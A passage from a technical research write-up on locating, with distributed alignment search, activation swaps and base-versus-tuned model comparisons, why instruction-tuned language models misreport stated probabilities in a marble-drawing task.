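If the swap at the end of the description has no effect on the report, it is hard to tell a computation failure from a routing failure. The network may compute the chance only after reading the question, by attending to the counts again. A sampling run that never computes the chance would then look the same as one that computes it at a position the experimenter didn't search. The chance could also be spread over several tokens or stored non-linearly, and DAS would miss it in either case.

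A swap at the description can also fail simply because the last position can still read the original 30 and 70 from their own tokens. Before swapping anything, the experimenter could block attention from later tokens to the counts. If the model's report stays correct, the information must reach it through other tokens, and a swap at those tokens becomes a fair test. If the report becomes wrong, the model depends on reading the counts directly, and the swap should include the count tokens.

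In an apparent readout failure, the report subspace is present in the sample run but has no effect there. Later layers may be failing to use it, or sampling may depend on another subspace that also encodes the chance. Steele and colleagues found something similar for colours, where the directions that controlled a reported colour differed from those that controlled a conclusion based on it. A search trained on the sample prompts can look for this other subspace. If it finds one with a graded effect, the error comes from how the network uses that subspace, and the report subspace is irrelevant to it.

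Late layers already contain the answer, so the useful results are the earliest layer where the effect appears and the layer where it stops being graded. Even these may not identify a single cause, because a network can both reduce the chance to a comparison and be biased toward the word "red".

### A base model and its tuned version

If a base model is better calibrated than its instruction-tuned version, comparing the two can help narrow down the cause of the tuned model's error. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, the base version of Mistral-7B missed a stated 70/30 split by 3 points, and the tuned version missed it by 30. For Qwen2.5-7B, the base version missed by 8 points and the tuned version by 30. The Mistral pair has the larger gap, so it is a good place to start if the difference also appears on marbles. Both versions should see the same worked examples, which they did not in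 that comparison.

Before running DAS, the experimenter can plot the tuned model's logit gap against the base model's for many bags. If tuning multiplied the gaps, the points would lie on a steep line through zero, suggesting a readout failure. If tuning added a preference for one word, the line would keep a slope of 1 but shift up or down, suggesting a competition failure. If only the more likely colour still mattered, the points would fall on two flat levels, which could come from computation, routing or readout.

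Li and colleagues produced the first pattern by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning. The reward was the same for certain letters, so it didn't favour any change in the models' preferences among them. Yet without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the log odds between those letters grew ten- to twentyfold. A tenfold increase would turn the correct log odds for a 70% chance, 0.85, into 8.5, which corresponds to a 99.98% chance. With the penalty, the log odds eventually returned to the base model's values. In small networks trained from scratch, however, training without the penalty often led to one fixed answer whatever the evidence, so the same kind of training can also produce a constant preference.

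The penalty protects calibration only if both colours earn the same reward. The theory that Li and colleagues use gives the best tuned gap as

gap_tuned = gap_base + (q_red − q_blue) / β,

where q is the expected reward for each answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose training rewarded a correct guess of the drawn marble with 1 point. For the 80/20 bag, red would earn 0.8 on average and blue 0.2. With β = 0.04, a value in the practical range, the gap would rise from 1.39 to 16.4. For the 60/40 bag it would be 5.4, and for the 90/10 bag 22.2. There is no evidence that developers train on such guesses, but the example shows that near certainty can coexist with a gap that still depends on the exact chance.

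DAS can then compare the internals of the two versions. The experimenter learns a subspace for the chance in the base model and tests it in the tuned one. If the subspace still controls the reports but has lost its graded effect on the sample, the tuning probably changed the path to the sampled answer. If it affects neither, the tuned model may have lost the variable or moved it to other directions, so the experimenter needs to repeat the search there. Loss seems less likely, because Li and colleagues' probes read inferred beliefs from three tuned Qwen models almost as well as from their base versions, with R² changing by at most 0.05. But those beliefs were about hidden Markov processes, and the evidence comes only from probes.

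A stricter comparison combines the two networks, which have the same number and size of layers. The tuned model runs up to some layer, and the base model's remaining layers then process its hidden states at all positions. If the sampled probabilities become calibrated, the tuned model's lower layers still supply the information needed, and the error arises above that layer. If they stay wrong, the lower layers may be at fault, or the base model's upper layers may not be able to read the tuned hidden states. Questions that both models answer correctly can test whether the upper layers can read those states. If the combined network fails on these questions too, its errors on the marble task can't be used to locate where the tuned model goes wrong.
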